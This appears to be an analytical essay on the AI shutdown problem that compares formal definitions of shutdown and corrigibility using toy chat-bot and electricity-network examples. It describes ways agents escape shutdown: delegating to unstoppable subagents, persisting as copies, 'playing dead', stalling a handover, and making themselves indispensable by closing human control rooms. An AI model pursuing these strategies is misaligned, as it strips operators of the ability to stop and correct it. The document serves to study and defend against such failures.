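Condition 2 of Proposition 18 assumes that a decision to stop brings about a shutdown in every situation the agent might face. Carey and Everitt count a system as shut down only when its subagents have stopped too. A control out of a robot's reach can cut that robot's power, but it won't stop a second robot that the first has put to work.

The opposite mismatch, in which a person shuts down a robot that has decided to continue, doesn't undermine the argument for alignment, which requires only that a robot's decision to stop always results in shutdown.

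### Why an agent might give up the ability to stop

The agent's earlier decisions affect whether condition 2 holds, because they determine what has to be shut down. Carey's faulty robot went around its button because its reward function was wrong, but an agent with the right goal may also give up its ability to stop.

Suppose the chat-bot can hand its conversations to subagents that are better at conversation but have no stop function. A user who likes the conversation with a subagent gets a utility of 3 instead of 1, and one who dislikes it still gets −1. As before, half of the users dislike the conversation. The bot's expected utility is 1/2 if it keeps the conversations and obeys, and (3 − 1)/2 = 1 if it hands them over, so a CIRL bot hands them over. The other three conditions hold, but half of the users are stuck in a conversation they dislike and can't end, and the policy isn't shutdown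 aligned.

If the bot could build equally good subagents that stop, it would prefer them, because they would be worth 3/2. It leaves out the stop function only if the benefit to users who like the conversation exceeds the harm to the others. Designers can therefore reduce the incentive to leave it out by making stoppable subagents nearly as useful as unstoppable ones.

Carey and Everitt describe how two other designs treat subagents. An agent built on utility indifference plans as though nobody will ask it to stop, so it would consider only the 3 and delegate. Under *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent prepares for both possible requests by maximising

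$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H=1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)]$$

$R^N$ is the reward for the normal task, and $R^S$ is −k if anything is still running after a request to stop and 0 otherwise. If $R^N$ is 3 with the unstoppable subagents and 1 without them, delegating scores 3 − k and keeping the work scores 1. The agent therefore keeps the work whenever k is above 2, however unlikely a request is. The CIRL bot, by contrast, keeps the work only if more than two-thirds of users dislike the conversation. But causal indifference may still leave the human misinformed.

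### Getting the signal to every subagent

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents across organisational boundaries, lists this kind of failure as a risk. When somebody terminates a supervisor agent, the subagents it launched may keep running with nobody monitoring or governing them. The framework attributes this to gaps in how operators manage their agents' identities and life cycles, and recommends that a signal to interrupt the supervisor also reach its subagents.

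It is difficult to guarantee that every subagent in a large system will stop. If 100 subagents each respond to the shutdown signal 99% of the time, independently of one another, all of them stop only about 37% of the time. By Carey and Everitt's definition, the system fails to shut down in the other 63% of cases, even if only one subagent is still running. The definition doesn't distinguish one leftover subagent from a hundred, though the difference may matter a great deal to the people affected.

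It may be safer to make subagents stop by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses the related problem of agents that exceed their authority, and recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action rather than once at the start of a task. If terminating the supervisor also cancelled its subagents' authority, they could take no further privileged actions, even if the stop signal never reached them. A lost message would then stop the subagents needlessly instead of letting them continue. The check would have to be outside the subagents' control, and it wouldn't prevent harm from actions that need no permission.

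Operators might also want to verify in advance that a subagent will stop. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility after an attacker has modified it. The proof relies on the fact that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually finish (the halting problem). An agent could run a program and ignore its off switch only if that program finished, so predicting the agent's behaviour would require predicting whether the program finishes. However, the paper shows that certification is feasible over a limited number of steps. Operators could therefore allow only subagents that pass such a check, and repeat it before the certified period runs out.

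### Copies that the agent can't see

Software agents can also be copied, which makes it less clear what has to stop. Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-slot Framework*, modelled agents as programs in numbered slots, which can be thought of as computers. At each step, every agent acts, and the environment copies some agents into other slots and deletes others. The agents don't learn their slot numbers or see the copying. An agent that wants to maximise its future rewards must then decide which rewards will be its own, and Orseau found no single obvious answer. The agent might count the rewards of all its copies, or only those received in its current slot.

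The companion paper, *Teleporting Universal Intelligent Agents* (2014), shows how much depends on this choice. In one experiment, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of R′, or have itself copied into another slot. The copy gets R, while the original gets nothing and is deleted one step later. An agent that counts only the rewards in its current slot never chooses to be copied. An agent that counts all its copies equally chooses it only if

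$$R > R'\,\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, R must be more than 11 times R′, because half of the weight goes to a copy that is about to disappear. AIXI, an idealised learner with unlimited computing power, simply chooses the larger reward. Orseau notes that it "never expects to be deleted", since the only agents left to learn from the past are those that survived it.

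A CIRL agent doesn't have to decide which copy is itself, because its objective depends on the effects on the human, whichever copy causes them. But it does have to know that the copies exist, or it may halt its own program while another copy keeps running. Carey and Everitt's definition covers subagents, but it is unclear whether that includes a copy someone else made, such as one a thief runs on a private computer.

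Designers could also build agents with AIXI's blind spot. Carey and Everitt point out that an agent has to understand the concept of shutdown to obey an instruction to shut down. An agent that learns only from its own history may never encounter an example of shutdown.

### How long the system has to stay off

Carey and Everitt's variable S records whether the system has shut down, but not for how long. Suppose the chat-bot follows "respect and obey", but a maintenance program restarts one in five of the conversations the chat-bot ends. A user who dislikes the conversation then gets −0.2 on average.

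If S = 0 means only that the bot stopped when asked, the bot is shutdown instructable. It obeys every request, and the user is vigilant. The bot is also cautious, because if it stopped for everyone, the restarts would leave users who dislike the conversation 0.2 worse off on average and the others 0.2 better off. But if S = 0 means that the bot stops and stays stopped, one request in five fails, so the bot isn't obedient and condition 2 doesn't hold.

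People who press a system's off switch usually want it to stay off. A definition that requires the system to stay off is more useful, but it also makes the agent's obedience depend on other people and their software.

### Systems that others depend on

Switching some systems off immediately may be dangerous. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system in charge of an electricity network. They suggest that a shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user.

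These two aims conflict for a while. To return control responsibly, the agent has to keep balancing supply and demand until human operators are ready to take over. If that takes an hour, a cooperative agent and a stalling one will both still be running half an hour after the request. Operators can tell them apart more easily if they agree on a procedure and deadline in advance. They also need a way to take control without the agent's help if it misses the deadline.

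An agent also cannot end all its influence, because the power stations it has started and the contracts it has signed remain after it stops. A practical definition of shutdown might require the agent to take no new actions and to give the operators a list of everything it has set in motion.

Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary with them. For example, it might be right for an agent to stop immediately on a test network but to hand over control on a live one. He also drops the requirement that an agent not cause shutdown requests, so an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may encourage people to stop it. This flexibility is sensible, but somebody has to judge which circumstances apply. If the agent does, it could keep running indefinitely because it wrongly believes the network can't operate without it.

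### An agent that nobody can afford to stop

An agent can obey every request and still be almost impossible to stop. Suppose the network agent decides whether to keep a human control room staffed. There is a 1% chance that its sensors will later fail in a way that the operators notice. If they do, letting the agent keep running would cause serious harm. The table gives invented values for the people the agent serves.

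| Control room | Agent runs normally | Agent runs with failed sensors | Operators shut the agent down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed | 9 | −50 | 0 |
| Closed | 10 | −50 | −100 |

With the room staffed, the operators stop the agent if its sensors fail, and the expected utility is 0.99 × 9 = 8.91. With the room closed, they let the agent run even if its sensors fail, because the utility is −50 if it runs and −100 if they stop it. The expected utility is then 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, so a CIRL agent closes the room.

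This agent would stop if anyone asked, and the operators count as vigilant because they have no reason to ask it to stop. Its decision to stop would bring about shutdown, as condition 2 requires. It is also shutdown aligned and beneficial. It fails only the caution requirement, because shutting it down would leave people with a utility of −100. An agent that must meet that requirement keeps the room staffed, which lowers expected utility by 0.49.

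Keeping the room staffed has that drawback, but it protects against a wrong estimate of the risk. Closing the room is better only if the chance of a sensor failure is below about 2%. If the true chance is 10%, an agent that closes the room achieves 4, while one that keeps it staffed achieves 8.1.

Carey and Everitt describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without disutility, but their formula concerns only the average utility of shutdown. Suppose that shutting the agent down is worth 1 on 99 days out of 100, because of improvements it has already made to the network, and −50 on the remaining day, when there is a storm. The average is 0.49, so the agent counts as cautious, even though shutting it down during the storm would do serious harm. One could instead require shutdown to be at least neutral in every situation the human can distinguish, but there may be no policy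 that satisfies this in a bad enough storm.

Whether an agent passes also depends on where people set the neutral level. Carey and Everitt let zero stand for whatever level of utility people require. If the designers of the network agent set zero at the utility of a blackout, an agent that has closed every control room will pass.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* assumes, in its single-round result on human benefit, that not taking the proposed action is worth at least zero on average over the game's starting states. The agent can't affect those states, so the result doesn't cover an agent that gradually makes itself indispensable. However, another part of the agent's utility penalises irreversible effects, which might discourage it from closing the control room.

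### Shutdown as a safe state

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) defines shutdown without reference to a request. In its model, an agent moves between states, and the designers label some of these safe, such as those in which the agent has switched itself off or handed control to people. The model assumes that the agent can't leave a safe state, which rules out restarts. In the main case, an environment counts as safe if every nearly optimal policy is certain to reach a safe state eventually.

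They used this definition to study what happens when the environment changes. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average. They proved that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best value does so in at most N + 1 steps. Condition 2 has no such guarantee, so an agent that controls its shutdown in testing might lose that control in deployment. But the result applies to agents with a known reward function, and a CIRL agent's designers don't know the human's reward function. The environments may also have to be almost identical for the result to hold. Gunter and colleagues also bound how quickly a fixed policy, such as a language model's, can become less likely to shut down as its inputs change, but language models are not CIRL agents.

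The result also excludes what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead", in which an agent enters a state that closely resembles a safe one but can later leave it. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving at each step, it stays still for 1,000 steps on average and then resumes. They proved that even a tiny change to an environment can create such a state, and that no nearly optimal policy then ever reaches a truly safe state.

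The definition can also be too lenient. An agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching off at random at each step will reach a safe state in about 1,000 steps on average, even if it ignores every request until then. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may resist shutdown temporarily or improperly influence the decision to shut them down. Designers can make the definition stricter, for instance by counting only shutdowns within five minutes of deployment. They can also exclude shutdowns that leave remote subagents running, though Gunter and colleagues warn that subagent creation may be hard to quantify.

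| Case | Carey and Everitt | Gunter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores requests but switches off in the end | Not obedient | Passes |
| Nobody ever needs to stop the agent, and it runs forever | Can pass | Fails |
| The agent stops, but its subagents keep running | Not shut down | Passes unless designers exclude such states |
| The agent stops, and somebody restarts it | Depends on whether S = 0 means staying off | Never reached a safe state |
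| Shutting the agent down does great harm | Not cautious | Passes unless designers count only harmless shutdowns |

Designers could combine the two definitions by requiring the agent and its subagents to reach, within a fixed time after a request, a state that they can't leave by themselves and in which somebody else is in charge. The electricity network's operators could test much of this with regular drills in which they take over and run the network without the agent. A drill would show whether the control room still works, but it might not reveal a hidden copy of the agent that stayed idle throughout.
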